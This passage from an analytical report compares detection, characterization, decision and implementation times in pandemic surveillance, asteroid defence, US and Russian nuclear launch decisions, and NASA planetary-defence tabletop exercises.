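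SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a public simulator that estimates how many people will have been infected by the time a detection system raises the alarm. The user enters assumptions about delay, sequencing costs and how much virus people shed. The simulator's developers warn that some of the inputs are "pretty rough". An online post about the simulator, *What's your theory for why the status quo tends to be wastewater?*, uses the example of a system that costs about $1 million a year and looks for obviously engineered variants of known human RNA viruses.

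Real networks are beginning to supply better ones. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents data from CASPER, a network of 27 sites in nine states serving 13 million people. The network collected 1,206 samples between December 2023 and December 2025 and sequenced about a billion read pairs from each. If all the sites ran throughout, each was sampled every 16 days on average, though some may have joined late and sampled more often.

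CASPER covers 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. If a virus spread evenly across the country and CASPER raised the alarm when 0.01% of the people it covers were infected, there would be 1,300 infections in the covered population and about 34,000 nationwide. The national total would be higher if the outbreak started far from any site. A model that gives only the share infected within the monitored area can therefore make detection look much earlier than it would be for the country. The alarm also provides little information about how dangerous the virus is, so characterization would still need to be done.

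### Building and flying a spacecraft

SMPAG's *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018), a draft that covers both scouting and deflection, has the most complete list of durations for an asteroid response. The third column assigns each step to one of the four phases.

| Step | Estimated duration | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the orbit precisely | Months to years | Characterization |
| Study the asteroid from Earth or Earth orbit | Days to months | Characterization |
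| Design, build and launch a scout (optional) | 2–3 years | Characterization |
| Examine the asteroid with the scout (optional) | Months to 2 years | Characterization |
| Begin a deflection effort once the threat passes the threshold | Indeterminate | Decision |
| Design the deflection mission | Months to 1 year | Implementation |
| Approve funding | Weeks to months | Decision |
| Build and test the spacecraft | 1–3 years | Implementation |
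| Approve the launch | Weeks to months | Decision |
| Launch and fly to the asteroid | Months to years | Implementation |

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) gives real dates to compare with these ranges. NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across, to change its orbit. The agency approved the preliminary design in June 2017 and the final design and assembly in August 2018. The spacecraft left Earth on 24 November 2021 and hit Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Design and construction took almost four and a half years after the preliminary design was approved, and the flight took another ten months.

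DART's schedule is evidence of what Kelley and Walker called a normal duration, but not of a crash duration, because nobody was in danger and NASA had no reason to pay for speed. When the launch slipped from July to November 2021, the impact still took place in autumn 2022 as planned, because NASA had timed it for the asteroid's close pass by Earth. Astronomers had known about the target for years, so the mission did not test detection or a decision under threat.

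A scout spacecraft can be simpler than a deflector, but it may have to reach a more difficult destination. *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* (Chabot, Atchison and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a scout would need to investigate an asteroid about 50 metres wide. This is the smallest size for which international and US protocols recommend a scout, and so the most likely to need one. Asteroids of this size hit Earth about once every thousand years, and about half of them will still be unknown after the Rubin survey and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope have finished.

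To find out what journeys a scout spacecraft might face, the researchers took 2,340 known potentially hazardous asteroids, shifted their timing so that each came closest to Earth in the early 2030s, and calculated millions of possible flights. A spacecraft able to reach more than 90% of these asteroids would have to handle up to 2.5 years of travel and a flyby at up to 25 kilometres a second, fast enough to pass the full width of a 50-metre asteroid in two thousandths of a second.

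Chabot and colleagues want the spacecraft to establish during that encounter whether the asteroid will hit and where, probably to within about 100 kilometres. It should also measure the diameter to within 10 metres and distinguish rock from metal, because a metal asteroid of the same size is much heavier. And it has to look for companions at least 10 metres wide, since deflecting one of two asteroids may not be enough.

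They give no construction schedule. If construction and launch preparation took the three years that the National Science and Technology Council allows, the longest of these flights would return its data 5.5 years after approval. Some flights would be much shorter, but in the Rubin simulation only 10% of asteroids between 50 and 140 metres gave more than a year of warning. Unless another telescope finds the asteroid earlier, a scout whose construction starts after discovery will usually be too late for the asteroids it is meant for.

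### Spacecraft and vaccines prepared in advance

One way to shorten the response is to build the spacecraft before anyone finds the asteroid. In the 2025 conference abstract *Rapid Response to an Impact Threat*, Nuth estimates that a typical research spacecraft takes four to five years to build, after considerable design work. He opposes saving time by skipping reviews and tests, because that makes failure more likely on a mission that must succeed. He notes that NASA abandoned its "faster, better, cheaper" approach to building spacecraft for that reason.

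Nuth proposes two levels of preparation. The cheaper is to complete the designs for a scout and a deflector and keep them up to date, though the first launch would still be several years off. The better is to build two of each and store them. They could launch within three to six months of approval, if the launch window allows. Agencies would replace them on a regular schedule and give the old ones to scientists for other missions, which would recover part of the cost.

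The scout has to be stored on the ground. Chabot and colleagues considered a single scout waiting in space and found that it could not reach 90% of the asteroids, because it would no longer have a rocket to give it the necessary speed in the right direction. They did not examine a fleet of scouts. A scout stored on the ground still needs a rocket at short notice, and Nuth's figure of three to six months depends on one being available.

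The boldest claim for preparation comes from Lubin and Cohen, who imagine a comet or asteroid 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, discovered six months before impact. They would break it up with nuclear devices early enough for the pieces to spread out and miss Earth. Their timing follows from the two speeds. A comet that approaches at 40 kilometres a second and a spacecraft that flies towards it at 10 close the gap at 50, so the spacecraft spends four fifths of the remaining time on the way:

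share of time left after interception = spacecraft speed ÷ (spacecraft speed + comet speed) = 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2

If the spacecraft leaves five months before impact, it arrives one month before it. The fragments then have to move apart at about 5 metres a second to clear Earth.

That leaves one month between discovery and launch for everything else. A later launch would take more energy, because the fragments would have to move faster and the energy needed rises with the square of their speed. If the launch came 2.5 months before impact instead of five, the fragments would have to move at 10 metres a second, and the energy needed to break up the comet would rise from 1.24 to about 4.3 megatons of TNT.

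The devices would have to release far more than that, because Lubin and Cohen assume that only 2.3% of the energy would go into moving material. They derive this figure from a 1962 underground nuclear test and regard it as pessimistic. At that efficiency, the comet would require about 13 tonnes of nuclear explosives and the denser asteroid about 83 tonnes, not counting casings and guidance. In a worst case, they estimate that about 4,000 devices would be needed.

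Lubin and Cohen describe all this as conceivable with "existing technology", which is optimistic. Current thermonuclear devices would probably not survive being driven into the surface at such speeds, and engineers have little experience of hitting anything that approaches so fast. They acknowledge both problems and write that the design work would have to be done long before the threat appeared. They also think it highly unlikely that we would have only six months' warning of a 10-kilometre asteroid, since astronomers can track objects that large far ahead. Their calculation is best read as an argument that physics does not rule out a defence, since it does not show that anyone could mount one today.

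The 100 Days Mission applies a similar idea to vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 governments took it up that year. The aim is to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took nearly eleven months from published genome to authorisation.

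Developers have to design the vaccine, make trial doses, test them on people and get a regulator's approval. They can't do all that in 100 days without preparation, so CEPI wants much of the work done beforehand. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and, in an emergency, adapt the closest one to the new virus. Hospitals would have trial networks ready, and factories would keep capacity they could quickly switch to the new vaccine. Researchers would also look for signs of immunity in the blood that show early whether a vaccine is likely to work. If the new virus came from a family without a prototype, developers would lose much of the head start.

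Even 100 days is a long time in an uncontrolled outbreak. If infections double every week, 100 infections become about two million in that time, so other measures would have to slow the virus until the vaccine was ready. At that rate, starting the 100 days a week earlier would halve the number of infections by the time the vaccine was ready, which makes earlier detection valuable even if nobody can develop the vaccine faster. The target also excludes the part of the implementation phase in which most people get a dose.

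Preparation of this kind moves work from the implementation phase to the years before onset. It also means deciding to pay for spacecraft or prototype vaccines before any threatening asteroid or virus has been identified, and a legislature can postpone that decision every year without visible harm. Nuth answers that people already install sprinklers in buildings that will probably never burn, because the system costs little compared with the building and the lives inside.

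### The missing decision phase

An emergency decision remains even when the equipment is ready, and most of these studies allow little or no time for it.

| Study or plan | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Software links the detections | Impact | None set aside |
| Farnocchia and colleagues | First orbit | Impact | None set aside; required lead time covers orbit refinement and evacuation |
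| Chabot and colleagues | Launch | Flyby | Before the clock starts |
| Nuth | Approval | Launch | Before the clock starts |
| Lubin and Cohen | Discovery | Impact | Part of the one month before launch |
| 100 Days Mission | Recognition of the threat | Vaccine ready for authorisation and production | None set aside |
| SMPAG | Detection | Assessment of the deflection | Weeks to months for funding, the same for launch approval; start of the effort indeterminate |

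This is a reasonable choice for a study of telescopes or flight paths, because astronomers have no good way to predict how long political leaders will take to decide. The results are still useful if the remaining time is treated as the maximum available for that decision.

Among asteroids over 140 metres wide for which the Rubin simulation recorded any warning, the median warning was 1,218 days, or 3.3 years. That is less than the four to five years Nuth gives for construction, so a scout built after discovery would be too late even if governments approved it the same day. A stored scout could leave three to six months after approval and fly for up to 2.5 years. The longest flight would leave four to seven months for characterization and decision together. SMPAG expects determining the orbit precisely to take months to years, and funding and launch approval to take weeks to months each. The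 scout could therefore easily arrive too late even with all the hardware ready. If it did arrive in time, it would only return data, and too late to plan a deflection.

For an asteroid of about 65 metres with 106 days of warning, the three to six months needed before launch would take nearly all of the warning time or exceed it. An evacuation would need about 11 days by Farnocchia's formula, leaving the authorities about three months to confirm the threat and decide.

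It is harder to say how much of that time leaders would use. Nuth notes that planners in most exercises seriously consider a deflection mission once the chance of impact reaches about 10%, and that the probability often climbs past that level and then falls as new observations come in. Leaders who know this have a reason to wait. SMPAG warns in its draft that leaders may have to fund a mission before they know whether the asteroid will hit, and expects the greatest uncertainty in the schedule to come from society rather than technology.

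## Reconstructed timelines of a nuclear launch decision

Studies of asteroid defence cover the timing of almost every step except the decision, whereas the main purpose of work on nuclear attack is to find out how many minutes a president would have to decide. No president has ever faced this choice with real missiles on the way, so analysts reconstruct the timeline from flight times, public doctrine and the accounts of former officials.

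Reconstructed timelines usually assume that Russia fires many land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, and that the president considers launching American ICBMs while the attack is under way.

### Thirty minutes, step by step

The timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) begins when Russia launches. Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote it for the disarmament group Global Zero. The last column sorts his steps into the four phases.

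| Minutes after launch | Step | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite registers the heat of the missiles' exhaust | Detection |
| 1–4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America | Characterization |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and any advisers they can reach | Decision |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | Decision |
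| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack | Characterization |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Decision |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order to the Pentagon war room and proves their identity with a code | Decision |
| 18–20 | The war room writes and sends the launch order | Implementation |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | Implementation |
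| 22–27 | The ICBMs leave their silos | Implementation |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States | Deadline |

Detection takes 1 of the 30 minutes (3%), characterization takes 3 (10%) before anyone calls the president, decision takes 13.5 (45%) and implementation takes 9.5 (32%). That leaves zero to three minutes of slack. The radars need another five minutes, but these overlap with the decision phase. Only seven minutes of that phase (23% of the 30) are for deliberation. The rest is spent reaching, briefing and identifying the president.

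The calls and the briefing could also count as characterization, because the warning teams are still assessing the attack. Characterization would then take 30% of the time before deliberation begins, and decision only 25%.

The timeline in Jeffrey Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* also lasts about 30 minutes in total, but gives the president far less time, two to three minutes at best. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Lewis works, made it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation. The figure was four minutes when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016) described the timeline.

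Other published estimates are higher. Responsible Statecraft (2021) gives under seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts expect less than ten. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote a maximum of twelve.

| Source | President's time | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 2–3 minutes | 27–28 minutes |
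| The same timeline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 4 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Responsible Statecraft | Under 7 minutes | Over 23 minutes |
| Blair | 7 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Congressional Research Service | Under 10 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
| Brown and Lewis | At most 12 minutes | At least 18 minutes |

Blair's and Lewis's estimates probably differ partly because they start counting the president's time at different points. In Blair's timeline, the president starts deliberating while the radars are still checking whether the attack is real. Lewis counts only the time left after a false alarm has been ruled out. If the president in Blair's timeline waited for the radars to finish, at minute 15, two minutes would remain, close to Lewis's figure. Blair and Lewis may therefore agree on how fast the equipment works but disagree on whether deliberating is useful before the second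 sensor reports.

The timelines may also differ on how long a launch takes. Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for ICBMs, while Blair's timeline has 9.5 minutes between the president's order and the departure of the last missile. The salvo itself takes five of those minutes, so part of the difference depends on whether launch time is measured to the first missile or the last.

These six figures are not independent. Lewis contributed to three of them, and Responsible Statecraft quotes his podcast. Brown and Lewis took their twelve-minute figure from a Global Zero commission, and the Congressional Research Service relies on Blair for launch times. NTI said in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), an earlier version of its page, that it had not independently verified the Martin Center's timeline.

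Outsiders can't check the figures against official ones either. Chambers and colleagues put some operational details in a classified annex to their study for Congress, and the public version has no minute-by-minute schedule. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What ‘A House of Dynamite’ Gets Right and Wrong* (2025) could say only that the procedures in the film's launch decision were generally plausible, given what is publicly known.

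All the timelines also assume that people and equipment perform on schedule. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the command's methods for estimating how reliable its procedures are may give commanders false confidence. The published times are therefore better read as what the system could achieve if everything went as planned.

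### Missiles from submarines

A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for that flight time, first with Blair's launch procedure and then with the two minutes that Brown and Lewis allow. It assumes the warning teams and the conference take as long as before.

| Minutes spent on | ICBM attack | Submarine attack, Blair's launch time | Submarine attack, two-minute launch |
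|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Characterization before the call | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching, briefing and identifying the president | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Deliberation | 7 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Implementation | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Slack | 0 to 3 | −5 | 0 |

Under Blair's procedure, the last ICBMs would launch five minutes too late even if the president decided instantly. The faster procedure gives the president two and a half minutes to decide, though many of the missiles might still be in their silos when the first warheads arrived. In both cases, officers can't do much to speed up satellite detection, the phone calls or the codes during an attack, so delays in those steps mostly shorten the president's time to decide.

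Some weapons could go undetected until no time remained for a decision. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Chambers and colleagues consider a cruise missile or manoeuvring hypersonic glider aimed at the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. A few extra minutes of warning might let the president leave the target area, which would reduce the pressure to order a launch before being killed.

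Russia has the same problem with American submarines. The Los Alamos Study Group (2024) published a timeline of 7 to 13 minutes for a Russian launch under short warning. The incoming missiles take one minute to rise into the radars' view, and the radars need another minute to track them. Leaders then confer for one to three minutes, the order takes two to four minutes to reach the crews, and the crews need one to three minutes to launch. The launched missile needs one more minute to get safely away from its silo.

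The opinion piece *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (Common Dreams, 2015) put Moscow's warning of an attack by American Trident submarines at six to seven minutes. Russia was then about to depend on ground radars alone. Even the fastest sequence in the budget would barely fit within that time, and the slowest would be six or seven minutes late. Russia has since launched a new class of warning satellites, Tundra (Los Alamos Study Group, 2022), which could give more time if they cover the right parts of the ocean.

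### Four false alarms

In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre in Colorado. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), American leaders discovered the mistake only when they checked the raw data from early-warning satellites, a standard part of the assessment, and saw no launches. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made the warning system display another nonexistent Soviet attack.

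Chambers and colleagues mention both alarms in one sentence and give no times. Blair's timeline suggests that officers had at most about nine minutes to characterize each alarm before the president would have been on the line, if procedures ran at a similar pace in those years. They settled both cases before a president had to choose a response, although senior-level checks had already begun in 1979.

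In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States. Soviet officials had 23 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to Connecticut Public's *In Renewed Focus On Nuclear Deterrence, Nonproliferation Expert Recalls A Close Call* (2016). Characterization and decision together had to fit within that time. The alarm ended when Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the signal to be a malfunction.

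In January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket off Norway to study the northern lights. It set off the Russian warning system, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the suitcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. The rocket was not heading for Russia, and no strike followed. The decision phase had begun before characterization was complete. Overlapping the phases would save months in building a spacecraft, but in a nuclear alert it can put a leader in a position to launch before anyone knows whether there is an attack.

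Chambers and colleagues write that officials correctly characterized every past false warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons, and that later safeguards have made a mistake even less likely. For example, a warning must now come from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

The record is too short to show that the risk is small. If one in five such alarms led to a launch, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8<sup>4</sup>) of getting through four without a launch. None of the four happened during a war between the two countries, either. Analysts use the international situation to judge whether a warning is plausible, which helps them dismiss a false warning in calm times but would make one more believable in a war. An enemy might also have damaged the satellites and radars they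 need to check it by then.

### What the study for Congress recommended

Congress asked for options to give the president more time, and Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises to assess them. Their study describes three phases (assessing the situation, developing and weighing options, and directing the forces) and four ways to relieve the pressure:

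1. Give leaders more time to gather information and deliberate.
2. Help them make better use of the time they have.
3. Reduce the need to decide quickly.
4. Remove the option of deciding quickly, in some or all circumstances.

Even perfect missile sensors would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time limits the time available. Chambers and colleagues see more promise in spotting launch preparations, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine of Soviet forces well enough to notice departures from it, but that capability has since declined. Chambers and colleagues also recommend planning in advance what information leaders would need after a nuclear strike.

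Training presidents and their advisers, and improving the procedures that support them, would bring the most benefit at the lowest cost. Military staff practise the procedures regularly, but cabinet members seldom do and might have to learn the vocabulary during a crisis. The study suggests yearly exercises and a handbook of likely crises. A former elected official could stand in for a president who is too busy to take part.

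Chambers and colleagues recommend reducing the need for speed with more resilient communications and plans to make the forces harder to destroy. Non-nuclear weapons that can strike quickly would help in a few cases. They point out that a launch within minutes is the least likely of the situations they studied. A president is more likely to have to respond to limited nuclear use in a regional war, with hours or days to decide.

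They reject the fourth way for several reasons. An enemy that expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has less to gain from attacking them. It also can't be sure how a president with only minutes to choose will react, which makes the attack riskier. If the United States instead made its missiles physically slower to launch, it would want to reverse this in a crisis, and Russia would have a reason to strike before the missiles were ready again. Crews who no longer trained for daily alert might also make more mistakes. A secret change of policy would avoid some of these problems, but other governments could find out.

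Chambers and colleagues note that a bipartisan commission in 2009 and a government review in 2010 also opposed taking the missiles off alert. They argue that the security situation has worsened since. A joint reduction in readiness with Russia might be worth pursuing, but they see little Russian interest in one.

### The case against launch under attack

Much of the opposing case rests on facts that the IDA study accepts. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and the United States has arranged its forces so that it does not have to rely on launching before impact. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already exploding in the United States. Bombers based at home begin attacking after 8 to 12 hours. Launching before impact therefore saves only the silo missiles, which carry one warhead each.

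Launching the US ICBMs would not stop the Russian warheads already in flight. If the attack is real and the president waits, the United States loses most of its ICBMs but can still retaliate from the sea. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war nobody intended, and the missiles could not be recalled. On this view, prompt launch adds little to the deterrence that submarines already provide, and it creates a small risk of accidental nuclear war.

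Defenders answer that the president is always free to wait, but critics doubt that this freedom would matter much in practice. In an essay published by Global Zero (2020), Blair argues that the momentum of war plans and procedures could push a president into ordering a launch. Presidents would receive prepared attack plans within minutes of the first signal, and often they have never rehearsed the choice.

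Some critics would change launch plans rather than make missiles slower to launch. Brown and Lewis take seriously the danger of a race to restore readiness in a crisis, so they propose changing the president's guidance to the military. The forces would plan and practise for retaliation days after an attack, and some submarines would stay on alert to give the president time to establish who attacked and on what scale. This addresses the objection about racing, because nobody has to restore readiness, but not the argument that an attacker might be bolder if it knew the silos would still be full.

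In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes a third choice, "decide under attack", as a compromise. The president would order a response that begins only after a few hours and could cancel it until then. Winnefeld once headed NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and had seen many exercises. He thought a president would very likely be uncertain in the vital minutes.

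| | Launch at once | Give no order | Order a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Retaliation that includes the ICBMs | No retaliation if the president dies and no successor can give the order | Retaliation hours later by submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs |
| The alarm is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | A close call, once the president cancels the order |

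The delayed order could still cause a war by mistake if, after a false alarm, the president died or the command system failed before anyone cancelled the order. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely. He would keep the ICBMs, and he would keep immediate launch as an option for a president who is certain.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the threat of a prompt launch adds to deterrence, which nobody can measure. Chambers and colleagues show why the threat might matter to an attacker, but not that it has ever deterred one. The critics have the better argument about planning, because a military that prepares for delay gives the president an alternative to launching quickly. Their argument for abolishing the option of prompt launch is weaker, at least while the command system might not survive a first strike.

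### Why the deadline is partly a choice

In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair dates the American launch procedure to the early 1960s. By then, ballistic missiles could arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 if launched from a submarine, and planners concluded that the launch order had to go out before the missiles destroyed the command system. The deadline thus depends on both the flight time and what the missiles would destroy, and the United States can change only the latter.

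For the ICBMs in Blair's timeline, the deadline for a decision is 17.5 minutes after the Russian launch, which is 27 minutes minus the 9.5 needed to launch the US missiles. A submarine at sea has no such deadline as long as it stays hidden and someone with authority can contact it. If the president is content to retaliate with submarines, the time available grows from half an hour to days, even with the same sensors and procedures.

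Several measures extend this protection to other forces. The United States has reduced its ICBMs to one warhead each, which makes them less rewarding targets, and in a crisis it can send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. It could also build mobile ICBMs. The Obama administration considered this but kept the missiles in silos, and Brown and Lewis doubted that the Air Force could afford a mobile fleet.

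The vulnerability of the command system creates another deadline. Submarines can wait for days only if a president or successor survives to give the order and can transmit it. Winnefeld expects it would be very hard to get a usable order from a successor if the president died before acting, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes American command and control as acutely vulnerable. A leader who fears losing contact with the forces may launch early even if the forces are safe. Some governments have tried to remove this deadline by partly automating retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system in 1985, or by delegating launch authority in advance.

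Official American policy has moved somewhat towards accepting delay. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. The Trump administration could reaffirm or change this position. Russia has a harder choice because it depends more on land-based missiles. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) says there was no reason to believe that either country had given up the option of launching on warning.

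New weapons may lengthen characterization even if the deadline stays the same. Russia tested its Sarmat missile in May 2026, and FPRI (2026), a US foreign policy institute, describes it as a revival of a Soviet scheme to attack over Antarctica and avoid American radars that face north. Infrared satellites can detect a launch from anywhere on Earth, so the first signal should still arrive within about a minute. But the radars that confirm an attack in Blair's timeline might detect such a missile late or not at all. The southern route is longer, so the president could have more minutes but still have to decide based on evidence from a single kind of sensor.

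## What tabletop exercises found

Tabletop exercises come somewhat closer to observed decisions than the reconstructed nuclear timelines, which contain none. Organisers invent an emergency, brief officials on it in stages and record the officials' discussions. NASA has run asteroid exercises with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) since 2013, and the research organisation RAND has run some on an emergency caused by AI.

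### Six months' warning and fourteen years' warning

Two of NASA's exercises are worth comparing because the warning time in the second was nearly thirty times as long as in the first.

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4* (2022) describes a February 2022 exercise with more than 200 participants, most of them firefighters, police, health workers and emergency managers in North Carolina. They worked through four dates in the scenario. Six months before the possible impact, the asteroid had a 71% chance of hitting Earth and was between 40 and 440 metres wide. Two months before, astronomers found it in images from 2015 and established that it would hit North Carolina. Only six days before impact did radar show that it was 70 metres wide. In the scenario, it then exploded about 13 kilometres up with the energy of 10 megatons of TNT.

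Experts told the participants at the start that six months was too short to deflect the asteroid. The United States also could not launch a scout spacecraft, or one to break up the asteroid, in that time. The remaining options were evacuation and a last-minute interception with a nuclear-armed missile. Nobody had studied such an interception well enough to say whether it would work.

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* (2024) describes a two-day exercise held in April 2024 with about 95 participants from US agencies and, for the first time, foreign space agencies and the United Nations. The fictional asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038, fourteen years and three months away. It was most likely 100–320 metres wide but could have been 60–800 metres, and an impact might have affected nobody or 20 million people. Telescopes could not observe it for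 the next seven months. The exercise was set entirely at this point in the scenario, so participants never saw the results of their choices.

In both exercises, note-takers recorded the discussions and participants filled in feedback forms after each session. In 2024, each session had at least four note-takers, and an average of 41 people returned each form. The evaluators used the notes and forms to list 11 gaps in 2022 and 13 in 2024. The table sorts these gaps by phase, though a few would fit in more than one row.

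| Phase | Gaps in 2022 (six months' warning) | Gaps in 2024 (fourteen years' warning) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Too little capacity to find asteroids early | None |
| Characterization | Weak radar for small, fast asteroids; no scout ready for a quick launch; slow reporting of fireballs; few people able to model an impact | No scout ready for a quick launch |
| Decision | Unclear law on nuclear devices in space; poorly understood missile option; damage maps that officials could not use without an expert | Unclear process for choosing missions; no agreed tolerance for risk; no go/no-go dates; confusion about SMPAG's role; open legal questions |
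| Implementation | Some agencies unfamiliar with the national system for managing incidents | Only one deflection method tested in space; unclear role for private companies; no international forum for disaster planning |
| Public information | Officials and public unfamiliar with the threat; weak plans against misinformation | No developed method for coordinating messages between countries; no prepared statements |
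| Several phases | None | Difficulty of keeping up the effort for 14 years; poorly understood links between the agencies' timelines |

Characterization accounts for four of the 11 gaps in 2022 and one of the 13 in 2024, while decision rises from three to five. The longer warning in 2024 may well explain the change, because there are many possible missions to debate with fourteen years left and few with six months.

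But the exercises differed in other ways. The first involved mainly local emergency workers, while the second brought together agencies that might fly a mission. One stated aim of the 2024 exercise was to explore how governments could decide on joint space missions, so the organisers were likely to find problems there. NASA had also crashed DART into Dimorphos between the two exercises, so the second group had a deflection method they knew could work. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that a longer warning moves the difficulty from measuring to deciding.

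### The missions on offer in 2024

NASA's *Module 2*, the slides for the session on space missions, describes two kinds of scout that participants could choose between. A flyby scout, the kind that Chabot and colleagues studied, would measure the asteroid's diameter to within about 10% but leave its mass uncertain by about 50%. A rendezvous scout, which stays alongside the asteroid, would reduce the uncertainty in both to less than 1%. A flyby scout usually takes three years to build and a rendezvous scout five.

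NASA gave participants a sheet of launch dates, colour-coded by building schedule. Red meant more than two years faster than standard practice, yellow about one year faster, and green standard. The colours below are inferred from that key and the usual building times. The last column, also not on the sheet, is the launch date minus the usual building time.

| Scout | Launch | Arrival | Colour | Latest decision date at the usual pace |
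|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyby | August 2024 | January 2026 | Red | August 2021 |
| Flyby | November 2025 | July 2027 | Yellow | November 2022 |
| Flyby | September 2027 | July 2028 | Green | September 2024 |
| Flyby | May 2029 | January 2031 | Green | May 2026 |
| Flyby | July 2032 | July 2033 | Green | July 2029 |
| Flyby | August 2034 | January 2036 | Green | August 2031 |
| Rendezvous | June 2026 | May 2028 | Red | June 2021 |
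| Rendezvous | July 2028 | December 2030 | Yellow | July 2023 |
| Rendezvous | July 2029 | December 2032 | Green | July 2024 |
| Rendezvous | July 2033 | December 2035 | Green | July 2028 |

Participants thought the red schedules were too risky and wanted to try for the yellow ones. The yellow flyby mission would launch 22 months before the first green one but arrive only 12 months earlier. NASA also put it in a higher cost band.

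Waiting for better data could delay the spacecraft missions by years. Telescopes would not see the asteroid again until November 2024, two months after the decision date for the September 2027 flyby and four months after the one for the July 2029 rendezvous. Engineers might be able to make up that time. If they couldn't, the next flyby in the table would deliver its data two and a half years later, and the next rendezvous three years later. NASA noted that other flybys were possible, so the delay might be shorter.

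The sheet also listed ways to deflect the asteroid. For a mid-range mass, one or two impactor launches would be enough in any window. For a mass near the top of the likely range, it would take seven or eight, or twelve in the last window, August 2034. Delay mattered far more for ion-beam spacecraft, which push the asteroid for years with their engine exhaust. At the mid-range mass, it would take three spacecraft if they launched in June 2026, eleven in July 2029, and more than twenty in July 2033. One nuclear device would be enough in any window, even for the heavier asteroid.

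Engineers would want to know the asteroid's mass before designing a deflection mission, but the first green flyby would not return its data until July 2028. By then, the impactors due to launch ten months later, in May 2029, would be mostly built. Governments could either build these impactors without knowing the mass, which overlaps implementation with characterization, or wait for the July 2032 launch window, which would leave four years to build for a known target.

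### Why participants doubted that anyone would pay for a scout

No participant in 2024 opposed sending a scout. The smaller group that drew up options for senior leaders proposed starting immediately on a flyby costing $200–400 million, aiming for November 2025 with September 2027 as a fallback. Another option was to start on a rendezvous scout costing $800 million to $1 billion. A third was to wait for the November observations.

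According to NASA, senior US officials thought Congress was unlikely to fund a scout until the probability of impact reached 100%. During the discussion, NASA's leaders predicted that Congress would wait only until the November observations. One participant wrote on a feedback form that "Congress will tell us to wait".

In November 2024 the impact point would still be uncertain by about the size of Earth, and an expert warned that the impact probability might not reach 0% or 100%. Observations in 2026 and 2027 would narrow the impact point to within 1,000 kilometres, which should almost settle whether the asteroid was going to hit. If Congress paid for a flyby at the end of 2027, engineers working at the usual pace would have it ready at the end of 2030, in time for the July 2032 launch. Its data would arrive in July 2033 instead of July 2028, leaving only 13 months before the last impactor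 launch on the sheet.

Funding rules are part of the problem. NASA needs a specific appropriation to start a new project. Without one, it would have to take money from other projects even for early studies, and those projects' supporters would object. Participants also expected Congress to hesitate because the asteroid might still miss, although a 72% chance of impact is already far above the thresholds at which US protocols recommend considering a scout or deflection mission. If the participants are right, written thresholds do little to speed up the decision phase, because the people who control the budget would apply a much higher threshold.

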